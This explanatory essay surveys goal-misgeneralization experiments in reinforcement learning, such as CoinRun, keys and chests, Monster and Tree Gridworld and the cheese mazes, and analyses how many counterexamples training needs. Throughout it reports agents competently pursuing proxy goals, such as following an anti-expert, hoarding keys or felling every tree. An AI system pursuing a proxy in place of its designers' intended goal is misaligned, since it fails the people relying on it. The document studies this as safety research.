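The proxy goal is to visit the spheres in whatever order the partner demonstrates. A counterexample would need a partner that demonstrated a wrong order, and the training bots did not do this because the environment told them the correct one. As training went on, the developers varied seven features of the task, but only two concerned the bot, its speed and how often it appeared or disappeared. They later tested the agent with bots whose movements contained random noise, which they note it had never experienced in training.

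The published version of the work, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), says that the agent had met only "near-perfect experts". The imperfection it describes is in the bot's route, not in the order of the spheres, where even a rare mistake would make the correlation incomplete. The bot goes through the centre of each sphere because that was easier to program, though touching the edge would be enough. An agent that copied the bot's exact path would therefore lose a little time, but it could copy the order, which is the proxy that matters for the test, and take its own shortcuts without losing any.

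The bot's disappearances don't provide counterexamples either. The agent earned reward during them by remembering what it had seen, but the bot could not lead it to the wrong sphere while hidden. Whenever the bot gave a demonstration, copying it was correct.

In the test described earlier, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere and stayed visible throughout. The agent followed it and scored far below a random policy over 100 random seeds in worlds with five spheres.

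The original developers had already seen signs of this. In one episode, the bot demonstrated a wrong order and then vanished, and the agent kept repeating that order alone. In another, the bot demonstrated the correct order for 900 steps before going wrong, and the agent followed it into the wrong spheres. The second episode is more striking because the agent had already collected rewards for the correct order, and in other episodes it could repeat a correct order from memory after the bot left. These are single illustrative episodes, but they fit the larger test with the anti-expert.

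The failure looks odd because the agent's network receives the previous step's reward as an input, so the agent could observe its own losses. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent could in principle easily work out that it was visiting the wrong spheres and start exploring.

But training gave the agent little reason to learn that response. With a reliable expert in view, a negative reward would normally have meant that the agent itself had strayed from the demonstrated order. The best response was then to go back to following the expert, which is the wrong response to an anti-expert. This is an inference from the training set-up, and nobody has shown that the network learned such a rule. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports a suggestive finding about a single unit in the network that became active when the agent entered a sphere. An unexpected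 loss weakened the unit's activity when the agent was alone, but not when the expert was present.

It is also unclear whether the agent was capable of the intended task. It could not solve the task when no bot appeared, so it might not have found the correct order by itself even if it had stopped following the anti-expert. Shah and colleagues define a failure like this as goal misgeneralization only if a small amount of tuning would bring out the ability to do the intended task. They treat this case as a clear example but do not report such a test.

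An earlier experiment by the developers shows that the ability was at least learnable. In a small, flat world with four spheres, an agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember its order, and finally to do without it. In the last phase, it tried spheres, used the rewards to infer the correct order, and completed the cycle more efficiently than the bot. The developers kept their main agent from reaching this phase by making the tasks harder as it improved, because they wanted to study imitation. The expert bots were just as reliable in the small world, so complete correlation between the two goals did not by itself make an agent keep depending on its partner.

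## Which cases are hard to place?

Keys and chests, Monster Gridworld and Tree Gridworld are hard to sort because the proxy goal in each is useful to the agent for a while. In keys and chests, the agent needs keys to open the chests that earn reward. In Monster Gridworld, shields protect the agent while it tries to collect apples. In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns reward by felling trees, and it does better by felling them faster until few are left. An agent that follows the proxy loses little reward in most training situations, so whether training contained counterexamples depends on how we count small losses and on when the large ones occur.

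### Keys and chests

Koch and colleagues adapted this game from Heist, another Procgen game. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

At test time, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it also went after keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these images while chests stayed closed. Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests".

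The agent's average reward was much lower on test levels than on training levels. But the maximum possible reward can also differ between them, because it depends on whichever is scarcer, keys or chests, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much reward the agent lost by pursuing the wrong goal. The agent's behaviour is better evidence that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

The sources disagree about whether training in the keys-and-chests game contained counterexamples. Koch and colleagues set the game apart from CoinRun and the mazes, and in the 2022 revision they also leave it out when they name the environments with underspecified rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, however, describe the environments from that paper as a group and give their training distributions an α of zero, which would mean no counterexamples. They are more cautious about their own version of the game, calling its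 ordinary training levels, which have 3 keys and 10 chests, "approximately non-distinguishing".

### What exactly is the proxy?

Much of this disagreement comes from the wording of the proxy goal. "Collect keys" could mean collecting keys and ignoring chests, collecting every key before opening chests, or valuing both. The wording matters because an agent that only collects keys earns nothing in any level.

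Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a proxy that gives a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η strictly between 0 and 1. This range excludes η = 0, which would reward only keys. They offer the formula only as an example, and elsewhere they call a proxy for this game "difficult to define". To measure how strongly trained agents pursued the proxy, they instead used the average number of keys in the agent's inventory. Their test levels had only 3 chests, so an agent carrying more than 3 keys was probably collecting too many.

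A small level shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the maze is a single corridor and the mouse starts at square 0, with keys at squares 1 and 5 to its right and chests at squares −1, −2, −3 and −4 to its left. There are twice as many chests as keys, as in the original training. As in the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a chest opened at step *s* is worth γ^(*s*−1), with γ = 0.999, and the episode ends once the mouse has opened as many chests as it can (here, two).

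The best route uses each key promptly. The mouse takes the near key at step 1, opens the first chest at step 3, takes the far key at step 9 and opens a second chest at step 16. The route's return is 0.999^2 + 0.999^15, or about 1.983.

A mouse that collects all the keys first gets them at steps 1 and 5, then opens chests at steps 11 and 12. Its return is 0.999^10 + 0.999^11, or about 1.979. It loses 0.004, or about 0.2%.

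Swapping the objects to put four keys on the left and two chests on the right gives a level with the test ratio. On the best route, the mouse takes two keys and opens the chests at steps 5 and 9. If it collects all four keys first, it opens the chests at steps 9 and 13.

| Route | 2 keys, 4 chests | 4 keys, 2 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.983 | 1.988 |
| All keys, then chests | 1.979 | 1.980 |
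| Keys only | 0 | 0 |

The proxy "keys only" doesn't describe the trained agent, which did open chests. An agent that followed it strictly would have earned no reward in training. If this were the proxy, the training level would be a large counterexample, as would every other level in which the agent could open a chest, and the correlation would be far from complete.

If the proxy is "all keys first, then chests", the training level is a counterexample when C is zero but not when C is above 0.004. For the weighted proxy, the answer depends on η. In the training corridor, a mouse following this proxy would gather both keys first only if η were below about 0.5, which would make a key worth more than a chest. With a higher η, it would take the best route and lose nothing.

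The test corridor separates the goals much more reliably. Opening the second chest ends the episode, so a mouse that values keys even slightly (any η below about 0.996) would collect all four before opening it. The training corridor can't create this conflict, because the mouse must collect both keys before it can open the second chest. The same is true in a larger maze whenever keys are scarcer than chests, which helps explain why levels with few keys are "approximately" non-distinguishing.

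### How much did the detours cost?

The losses in the corridor are tiny under both ratios, partly because the corridor is so short. In the full game, an agent that opens three chests before the 128-step limit earns at least 3 × 0.999^127, or about 2.64, and no agent can earn more than 3. So even the worst route that opens all three in time loses less than 0.36.

Larger losses occur only if the agent runs out of time or stops going for chests. Each chest left closed at the end reduces the reward by nearly a full point. Collecting ten scattered keys can involve much longer detours than collecting three, so the agent is more likely to run out of time in the test levels. The agent that chased its own inventory in the original experiment also lost reward because it never returned to the remaining chests.

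That odd behaviour points to a further proxy, "go to any key on the screen", which training did penalize. Whenever the agent picked up the last key in a training maze, the only key still visible was the one in its inventory, and going after that one would have kept it from opening the last chest. This situation must have been common, since an agent has to pass through it to finish a training level. The agent may have failed at test because it had seldom held so many keys at once in training. Its ordinary key-collecting and its occasional fixation on the inventory are therefore classified differently, even though both can look like a liking for keys.

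The most natural description of the main behaviour is "all keys first, then chests", which makes this a case of *incomplete correlation with low-penalty counterexamples*. With C set to zero, a counterexample is any training level where the agent would do better to open a chest before fetching the next key. There were probably many, since the agent will often have had a chest nearby and the next key far away. But fetching the key first usually lost so little reward that training gave the agent only a weak incentive to change.

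This makes the case almost the reverse of Waterbirds, where counterexamples were rare but a classifier that relied on the background got every one of them wrong. It also shows that α alone can mislead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the original game an α of zero, which makes sense if α counts only costly counterexamples but is wrong if it counts all of them. They classify their own levels by the number of keys and chests without checking the layout, and they acknowledge that an unlucky layout could put a key-hoarder at a significant disadvantage even with 3 keys and 10 chests. So when they vary α in this game, as the next section describes, they vary the share of levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, and some weaker evidence against the proxy is present throughout.

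### Monster Gridworld

The game with apples, monsters and shields raises a similar problem, but the situations where pursuing the wrong goal lowers reward come late in an episode. Shah and colleagues start the agent on a 14-by-14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 reward for each apple and loses 1 each time it collides with a monster without a shield. It can't simply outrun the monsters, because each has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, which makes it slightly faster than the agent on average.

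Shields are very valuable at first, since an agent without one can lose a point to the same monster again and again. While monsters are chasing the agent, a shield can be worth more than an apple.

Shah and colleagues trained ten agents at each of three episode lengths (25, 100 and 200 steps) for at least 3 billion steps, by which time performance had levelled off. They dropped the best and worst agents at each length and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps each.

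The 100-step and 200-step agents behaved almost identically. After destroying the monsters, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests that they took only the shields in their way. The 25-step agents kept seeking shields, but not exclusively. Shah and colleagues place them in the middle of a spectrum from pursuing shields only while monsters are present to always favoring them over apples.

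Unlike the 25-step agents, the 100-step agents were trained on the later part of an episode, when the board was often clear. They avoided the problem without more training data. For the same 3 billion steps, they would have had only a quarter as many episodes.

Whether the short episodes contained counterexamples depends first on whether a level includes its time limit. It has to, because rewards after step 25 could not affect the training of the 25-step agents. The same layout can therefore be a counterexample with a limit of 200 steps but not with a limit of 25. If a level were only the starting layout, with no time limit, nearly every training level would be a counterexample, because a skilled agent would eventually clear the board and a shield-seeker would then miss apples.

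Some of the 25-step episodes were still counterexamples. Monsters were almost, but not quite, always present, which implies that agents sometimes cleared them in time. Each run lasted 3 billion steps, or at least 120 million episodes. If only one in a million left the agent with no monsters and enough time to reach another apple, each run would have contained about 120 counterexamples.

The always-shields proxy can fail even before all the monsters are gone. Each shield destroys one monster, so an agent that holds three shields with three monsters left gains nothing from a fourth, and it loses reward if it passes up an apple to get one. The intended behaviour is therefore slightly more subtle than "shields while there are monsters, apples afterwards".

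### Does information in the rewards count as a counterexample?

Shah and colleagues remark that training in Monster Gridworld contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. Someone with a complete training log could work out within a few episodes that shields give no reward. CoinRun is different because the agent always reached the coin and the end of the level together, so no one could work out from a complete log which of them had earned the reward.

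Picking up a shield during a chase prevents later losses, so training reinforces it, much as it would if shields earned reward directly. The training method does not use the log to work out what the designers meant to reward. To learn that shields are not always worth taking, the agent needs experience of situations in which taking one leads to a *lower* return than doing something else.

The remark alone therefore doesn't settle the verdict. Keys and chests is an especially clear example, because every training level showed that keys earned nothing and chests earned reward. In both games, it was ambiguous how the agent should act once it had enough of a useful object, but the answer rarely mattered in training.

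The 25-step agents belong under *incomplete correlation*. Their training contained counterexamples, but these were rare, came late in the episode and usually lost the agent little reward. An agent that cleared the board at step 22 had only three steps left in which to miss an apple. This fits the intermediate behaviour that Shah and colleagues found, since a small penalty might have weakened the preference for shields without removing it. The fit is not strong evidence for that explanation, though, because inductive bias could also have left the agent with a mixed preference.

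In Monster Gridworld, the counterexamples also depend on the agent's own play. The board becomes empty only because the agent has collected shields and used them, so a clumsy agent would rarely see an empty board even in a long episode, and a better one would see it sooner. The share of training episodes that penalize the proxy can therefore rise during training even if the level generator stays the same. We can calculate α for CoinRun from the generator before training begins, but for Monster Gridworld we also need to know how well the agent plays.

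### Tree Gridworld

In Tree Gridworld, the share of counterexamples depends almost entirely on the agent's skill. Shah and colleagues put an agent on a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and gave it a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped down. The agent acted and learned in the same environment throughout, with no episodes, resets or separate test, and its training data at any moment was everything it had experienced so far.

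Trees grow back, but more slowly when fewer are left. With *n* trees standing, and *n* below 10, the probability that a new one appears is

*r* = max(*r*min, *r*max × log(1 + *n*) / log(1 + 10)),

where *r*max is 0.3 and *r*min is one in a million. If this probability applies at each step, it gives the following rates.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
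| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 0.243 | 4.1 steps |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

An agent can't keep chopping trees faster than they grow, so their growth rate also limits its long-run reward. The intended goal is to chop sustainably, leaving enough trees standing for new ones to appear quickly, while the proxy goal is to chop as fast as possible.

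Overcutting does fairly little harm until the last tree. Going from nine trees to three reduces the growth rate by about 40%, and the forest can recover even from a single tree. Chopping that tree earns one more point, but the next one then takes a million steps to appear on average. A sustainable rate of about one tree every four steps could have produced roughly 250,000 trees in that time.

Shah and colleagues ran the agent in 256 copies of the grid at once and followed its behaviour using a measure they call affinity. For a given number of trees, affinity compares the agent with one that moves at random and one that greedily goes for trees:

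affinity = (agent's return − random return) / (greedy return − random return).

An affinity near 0 means that the agent chops about as much as the random one, and an affinity near 1 means that it chops about as much as the greedy one. To measure affinity for three trees, for example, each 200-step trial started with three trees placed at random, and replacements appeared immediately to keep the number fixed. The measure is imperfect because the trees still standing in the real game tend to be far from the agent, whereas the trials place them at random. But unlike reward alone, it separates the agent's tendency to chop trees from the number of trees available.

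They mark four points in the run:

- **Point A.** The agent acts at random and rarely chops anything, so most grids have all ten trees.
- **Point B.** The agent has learned to chop, and its reward has just peaked. It still goes after trees when only one to three are left, and it soon clears most of the grids completely. A long period of almost no reward follows.
- **Point C.** The agent's affinity is close to zero when one to three trees remain. The trees begin to recover, and so does its reward.
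- **Point D.** The agent mostly leaves trees alone when there are six or fewer, and its affinity rises sharply at seven. Grids usually have between six and nine trees.

These points come from one randomly chosen run, but Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern with other random seeds.

### A class that changes during training

Before point B, the agent chopped too slowly for the proxy to do much harm. Trees were plentiful, and chopping faster almost always increased its reward, so its experience fitted "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" about equally well. The two goals were almost completely correlated, except that thinning out the trees slightly reduced its reward.

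After point B, the agent was skilled enough to pursue the proxy fully, and it met counterexamples in most of its 256 grids. The proxy no longer always matched the intended goal, and the evidence against it was overwhelming. The agent's own competence had moved it into situations where the two goals called for different behaviour, while the rules, the reward and the way trees grew stayed the same.

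The formal definition of a counterexample doesn't handle this case well. Each copy of the game is in effect one endless level, and a policy that always chops as fast as possible does terribly over the long run. Under the formal definition, every level was therefore a counterexample from the first step, and α was 1 throughout. This describes the game correctly but doesn't explain why the agent was still following the proxy at point B.

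The procedure set out earlier starts with the level generator, and the agent's experience doesn't change the class. That works when the agent doesn't influence which situations occur. In Tree Gridworld it does, so it is more useful to ask whether the agent's experience up to a given time contains a counterexample. This puts the case under nearly complete correlation before the deforestation and incomplete correlation afterwards.

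The agent's behaviour at point B fits the behavioural definitions of goal misgeneralization because it was competent and directed at something other than sustainable chopping. Calling this a wrong goal may still seem excessive, since the agent could simply have been inexperienced. Any learner makes mistakes before it finds out about a danger, and this one did correct itself in the main experiment.

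The capability requirement from Shah and colleagues is harder to assess. They list chopping trees at a given speed as one of the agent's capabilities, which would mean that it only needed to slow down when trees were scarce. The long recovery is little evidence of how hard this is to learn, because an agent on a bare grid has almost nothing to learn from. A better test would be to take the agent from just before point B, train it briefly on grids with only a few trees, and see how quickly it changes.

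The result also needs replication. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) reports that the original researchers confirmed they never released their code. The project rebuilt the game from the published description as Treechop, an open-source Procgen environment with richer graphics than the original's grid of ones and zeros. It ran a learning agent for about 100,000 steps but had not yet tried to reproduce the deforestation. A full attempt would take about 30 hours on a suitable graphics processor and cost an estimated £45. The deforestation is unsurprising given the growth rule, since any agent that becomes good at chopping before it learns restraint will probably clear the grid. The length of the collapse and the later recovery are less certain, because they may depend on details of the agent and its training.

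Recovery also depended on the very small chance that rule gave a bare grid of growing a new tree, which happened only once in a million steps on average. Because the agent was learning from 256 grids at once, a tree would still appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps if all were bare. If the agent happened to leave that tree standing for a dozen steps or so, a second would probably grow, and the agent could begin to benefit from waiting.

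Shah and colleagues also ran the game with *r*min set to zero, so that a bare grid stayed bare. The agent again chopped down every tree, and it never recovered. Its experience now included a clear counterexample, because the rewards stopped when it felled the last tree. But every action on a bare grid earns the same reward of zero, so the agent could not discover a better policy by trying one.

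## How many counterexamples are enough?

No fixed share of counterexamples is enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In a simple maze game, agents kept seeking the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were counterexamples. In another maze experiment, the agent still favoured the area around the corner even though the cheese was away from the exact corner in most training levels. The outcome depends on how many counterexamples the agent meets, how much reward it loses in each one, the network, and what the network receives as input.

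All the agents in these experiments learned by standard training, in which the levels come from a distribution that stays the same throughout.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin appeared at a random spot instead of at the right-hand end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made agents much less likely to miss a randomly placed coin and run on to the end. This failure became rarer still as the share increased.

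That 2% is about 2,000 of the usual 100,000 training levels, and an agent that ignored coins would still have earned the reward in some of them. In the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, even random rightward moves hit more than half of the randomly placed coins, so an agent that just ran right might have missed the coin in only about 1% of its training levels.

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share of random coins between zero and 2%, so a smaller share might have worked. More random coins brought further improvement, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun.

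Shah and colleagues varied where the coin could appear in training, setting its position as a percentage of the level's length in steps of 10 points. When they spread coins evenly over the last 20% of the level, the coin could be at 80%, 90% or 100%, so it was short of the end in about two-thirds of training levels. On average over 10 training runs, these agents also collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

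The counterexamples did not have to cover every position in the test. An agent that learned to stop for a coin 80% of the way along the level could also stop for one at 30%, where it had never seen a coin. The counterexamples were all close to the end, but an agent that ran past the coin and stayed at the wall still got no reward.

### Moving the cheese

Langosco and colleagues weakened the correlation between the cheese and the upper right corner of the maze by letting the cheese appear anywhere in a square region there. The region's size ranged from 1 (the corner alone) to 16, on a grid 25 squares wide. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was no longer a perfect proxy.

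*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* studies the agent trained with cheese in the 5-by-5 region. The researchers ran it in 10,000 new mazes and kept those where the cheese lay outside that region and the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the 5,239 remaining mazes.

A logistic regression, a statistical model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, used three distances to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese. It was correct in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would get it. The mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from that square in a straight line. None of these distances should stop a mouse that pursues only cheese, because going to the corner instead earns it nothing.

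The researchers also examined a layer of the network with 128 channels, which are grids of numbers. Eleven of these tracked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the values in those eleven channels with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The network had therefore learned to use the position of the cheese, but it had also kept a tendency to go to the top right.

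The researchers briefly examined the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, one for each region size from 1 to 15. The networks for sizes 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top right. The other 13 sometimes did, but in each, the mouse was less likely to get cheese that was farther from the corner. This was true even at size 15, where the region covers more than a third of the full grid and all of the smaller mazes.

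### Frequent and costly counterexamples

If all 25 squares of a 5-by-5 region were free, a randomly placed piece of cheese would miss the exact corner 96% of the time. The true share is a little lower because walls fill some of the squares, but still far higher than the 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun. So it may seem odd that the mouse kept any preference for the corner.

One reason is that heading for the corner first barely reduced the mouse's reward. Suppose the corner is 30 steps away, and the route to the cheese branches off after 26 steps and continues for another 4. Going straight to the cheese takes 30 steps. Visiting the corner first takes 38, because the mouse has to walk 4 steps back to the branch. If the cheese gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.999, as before, the direct route earns 0.999^29, or about 0.971, and the detour earns 0.999^37, or about 0.964, which is less than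 0.8% lower.

A mouse that stayed in the corner would lose all the reward, so this maze still counts as a high-penalty counterexample to "go to the corner". Training on such mazes quickly discourages the mouse from waiting in an empty corner, but does much less to discourage it from heading for the top right and looking for cheese when it gets there.

The average reward that training could recover by correcting a behaviour is the share of levels in which the behaviour loses reward multiplied by the average loss in those levels. If the mouse made the 8-step detour in 96% of mazes, it would lose about 0.7% of the available reward. If it stayed in an empty corner in 1% of mazes and got the cheese promptly in the rest, it would lose about 1%. Rare counterexamples can therefore create a stronger incentive to correct the agent than very common ones.

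The detour may even overstate the loss. A mouse that goes *towards* the top right, and turns off for the cheese once it is close, might lose nothing. The 5-by-5 training mazes contain few or no counterexamples to this proxy, although they contain many to the proxy of reaching the exact corner. Going towards the top right also describes the trained network better, since the network pursued cheese more reliably near the corner than far away.

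The same reasoning helps explain the network for size 2. The cheese could be on any free square of a 2-by-2 region, so it was often not in the corner. But the mouse can enter the corner only from the two squares beside it, which are both in the region, so it would often have picked up the cheese on the way.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a more systematic test, building three games in which they could set the share of counterexamples. For each game, they wrote one generator for ordinary levels and another for counterexamples, then drew a fraction α of the training levels from the second. They tried values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, as well as 0 and 1.

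Two of the games, Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, are the versions of the cheese maze and of keys and chests described earlier. The third, Cheese on a Dish, adds a dish to the maze. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In ordinary levels, the cheese is on the dish at a random spot, so the mouse can't rely on a fixed location. In counterexamples, the cheese and the dish are placed independently. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either one, so a mouse that goes to the dish cannot return for the cheese.

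After training, they tested each agent on 256 counterexample levels.

| Game | Ordinary training levels | Counterexamples | Share needed with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese at a random spot | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish at independent spots | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

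Below these shares, agents did well on ordinary levels but poorly on counterexamples, where their scores on the proxy goal rose as their scores on the intended goal fell.

These failures occurred despite many counterexamples. At a share of 1%, each batch of 256 levels contained two or three, and a full run of Cheese in the Corner contained about 16,000. That is about eight times the roughly 2,000 random-coin levels that helped so much in CoinRun. But the CoinRun agents replayed the same levels many times, and an agent running right often hit a coin by accident and could learn from the reward. The two games also used different images and training settings, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

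The threshold in Cheese in the Corner is also less sharp than a single figure suggests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent for each share of counterexamples in training, using 122 copies of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with a larger share reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some still failed in certain places. An agent can therefore do well on average and still reliably miss the cheese in those places.

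A further experiment confined the counterexamples to a square region around the corner. Standard training scored poorly when the cheese could be anywhere at test time, whatever the size of the region. But standard training also does poorly when rare counterexamples can appear anywhere in the maze, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of their position. The result therefore does not necessarily conflict with CoinRun, where coins near the end were enough.

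More counterexamples are not always better. When levels with 10 keys and 3 chests replaced all the ordinary training levels in Keys and Chests, agents did worse on the ordinary levels because they had never had to play with few keys.

### Why training can tolerate rare counterexamples

Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent the limits of real training with a threshold, ε. They assume that standard training may stop at any policy whose average return over the training levels is within ε of the best possible, with returns scaled from 0 to 1.

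Their Theorem 1 concerns a shift from training levels, a fraction α of which are C-distinguishing, to deployment levels, a larger fraction β of which are. All other levels are non-distinguishing. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both of these conditions:

V(π; training, *R*) ≥ V\*(training, *R*) − ε

V(π; deployment, *R*) < V\*(deployment, *R*) − βC

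Here V is the average return under the intended goal, *R*, and V\* is the best average return any policy could get. The first condition means that training may accept the policy, and the second means that the policy then falls short by more than βC in deployment.

The proof builds such a policy level by level:

1. In each counterexample, the policy does something that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C on the intended goal. The definition of a C-distinguishing level guarantees that such behaviour exists.
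2. In every other level, the policy does anything that is optimal for the proxy. Since these levels are non-distinguishing, this is also optimal for the intended goal and loses nothing.
3. In training, the policy can lose reward only in counterexamples. It loses at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε.
4. In deployment, it loses more than C in a fraction β of levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

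Suppose the best possible return is 1 in every level, and an agent following the proxy gets 0 in each counterexample and 1 in every other level. If 1% of training levels are counterexamples (α = 1%), this agent averages 0.99 in training. Training that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore produce this agent. If 90% of deployment levels are counterexamples, its average in deployment falls to 0.1.

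Step 3 covers the worst case, where the agent loses the full return in every counterexample. If it loses only L on average, its training loss is αL, and the same argument works whenever αL ≤ ε. Counterexamples can therefore be very common without ruling the policy out, if the agent loses little in them on average. In the detour example, α was 96%, but the mouse lost only about 0.7% overall, so training that stopped within 1% of the optimum could still end with this policy.

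The theorem does not show that training will find the bad policy. A policy that pursues the intended goal everywhere has an average loss of zero, so it also meets the first condition. The theorem gives no reason to expect training to find one policy rather than the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they are describing what is possible, not modelling inductive bias.

It also doesn't guarantee safety when α is greater than ε. If α is 10% and ε is 1%, a policy that loses everything in every counterexample is too far from the optimum, but one that loses everything in only a tenth of them is still close enough. If the cheese is in the same part of the maze in all of that tenth, the agent could fail there every time in deployment, much like the mice with blind spots.

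The theorem therefore could not have predicted the 1% and 10% thresholds in the grid worlds, which come from experiments. Predicting them would require knowing how close training gets to the optimum and which policies within that distance it tends to find.

### What moves the threshold

Longer training should help, because it usually brings an agent closer to the optimum and so lowers ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish by extending standard training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million. With counterexamples in 0.1% of levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. With smaller shares, extra training helped less and less. Even after 1,500 million steps, these agents did worse than agents trained for 200 million steps with most regret-based methods, which deliberately seek out levels where the agent does badly.

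Longer training also means more counterexamples in total. At a share of 0.1%, there are about 1,600 in 200 million steps and about 11,700 in 1,500 million. A share of 1%, which was enough after 200 million steps, gives about 15,600 in that time. At 0.01%, even the longest runs would contain only about 1,200. These figures fit the idea that agents in this game need several thousand counterexamples, whether they come quickly or slowly. But the experiment used only three training runs per setting and was not designed to separate the effect of the number of counterexamples from the effect of their share.

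The threshold can also change when the levels and rewards stay the same. The mouse in Cheese on a Dish receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of thing with ones and zeros. One grid marks the cheese, but in the main experiments six identical grids mark the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the copies to bias the network towards the dish and make the failure clearer.

With a single grid for the dish, standard training was fairly robust even with very few counterexamples. Adding copies of that grid made misgeneralization much more likely. The copies add no information and don't change any policy's reward, so Theorem 1 applies equally in both cases, but they do change the network's inductive bias. The 1% threshold for this game is therefore partly a result of showing the dish six times.

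Chance also affects which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified maze in which colour and shape both reliably identified the target. They found that repeating the same training with a different random seed could change which feature an agent preferred, and that some seeds produced agents that behaved very atypically on unfamiliar mazes. Training contained no counterexamples, so the effect may be weaker when it includes some. But near a threshold, where the wrong goal reduces training reward only slightly, the seed could still make a large difference.

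Most of the experiments on counterexamples are too small to show how many are enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained eight agents per setting in Cheese in the Corner, and the comparison of region sizes in the cheese maze used one network per size. Averages over so few runs can show roughly where agents begin to pursue the intended goal, but not whether a given share of counterexamples is safe, because a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs would probably not appear among eight.

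## Without counterexamples, what decides which goal is learned?

When training contains no counterexamples, pursuing the proxy earns the same reward as pursuing the intended goal, so which one the agent learns depends on the network's inductive bias, what the agent learned earlier, and chance. Researchers have mostly studied this with coloured shapes. They train a network on objects whose colour and shape always go together, then separate the two and see which one it follows. In several studies the network follows colour, but in a detailed 2026 study of agents in mazes, the agents usually follow shape.

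### The yellow line

In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line appeared at a random spot in each maze, so the agent couldn't rely on a fixed location as it had with the cheese. At test time, each maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem instead. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there.

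It isn't clear that choosing the yellow gem over the red line is a failure. The training reward was for yellow lines, and neither object is one, so the reward doesn't rank them. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward is for the coin wherever it is, so going to the coin is still correct in the test levels.

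The features are perfectly correlated in training whichever one the designer cared about, but the maze is more useful for measuring inductive bias than as an example of an agent going wrong.

The reported 89% is also a rough measurement. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that when the game's image was shrunk to the 64-by-64 pixels the agent receives, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. If these disappearances were independent, an agent that had no preference and went to whatever it could see would have taken the gem about 65% of the time, and one that always chose the gem when it was visible would have taken it about 85% of the time. The result therefore still suggests a preference for the gem, but in many trials the agent probably never saw the line.

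### One colour channel at a time

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the game with 5-by-5 mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed between them, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object 80% of the time counted as a full preference.

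Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. If the agents had simply valued yellow more than line shapes, changing the line from red to green should have mattered less.

The likely explanation is how the agents receive colour. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line on a black background using only the red or only the green grid. An agent that relies on the green grid would miss a red line on that background and go to the gem. If the line is green, that agent can detect both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that rely on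 the green grid are the ones that choose the line.

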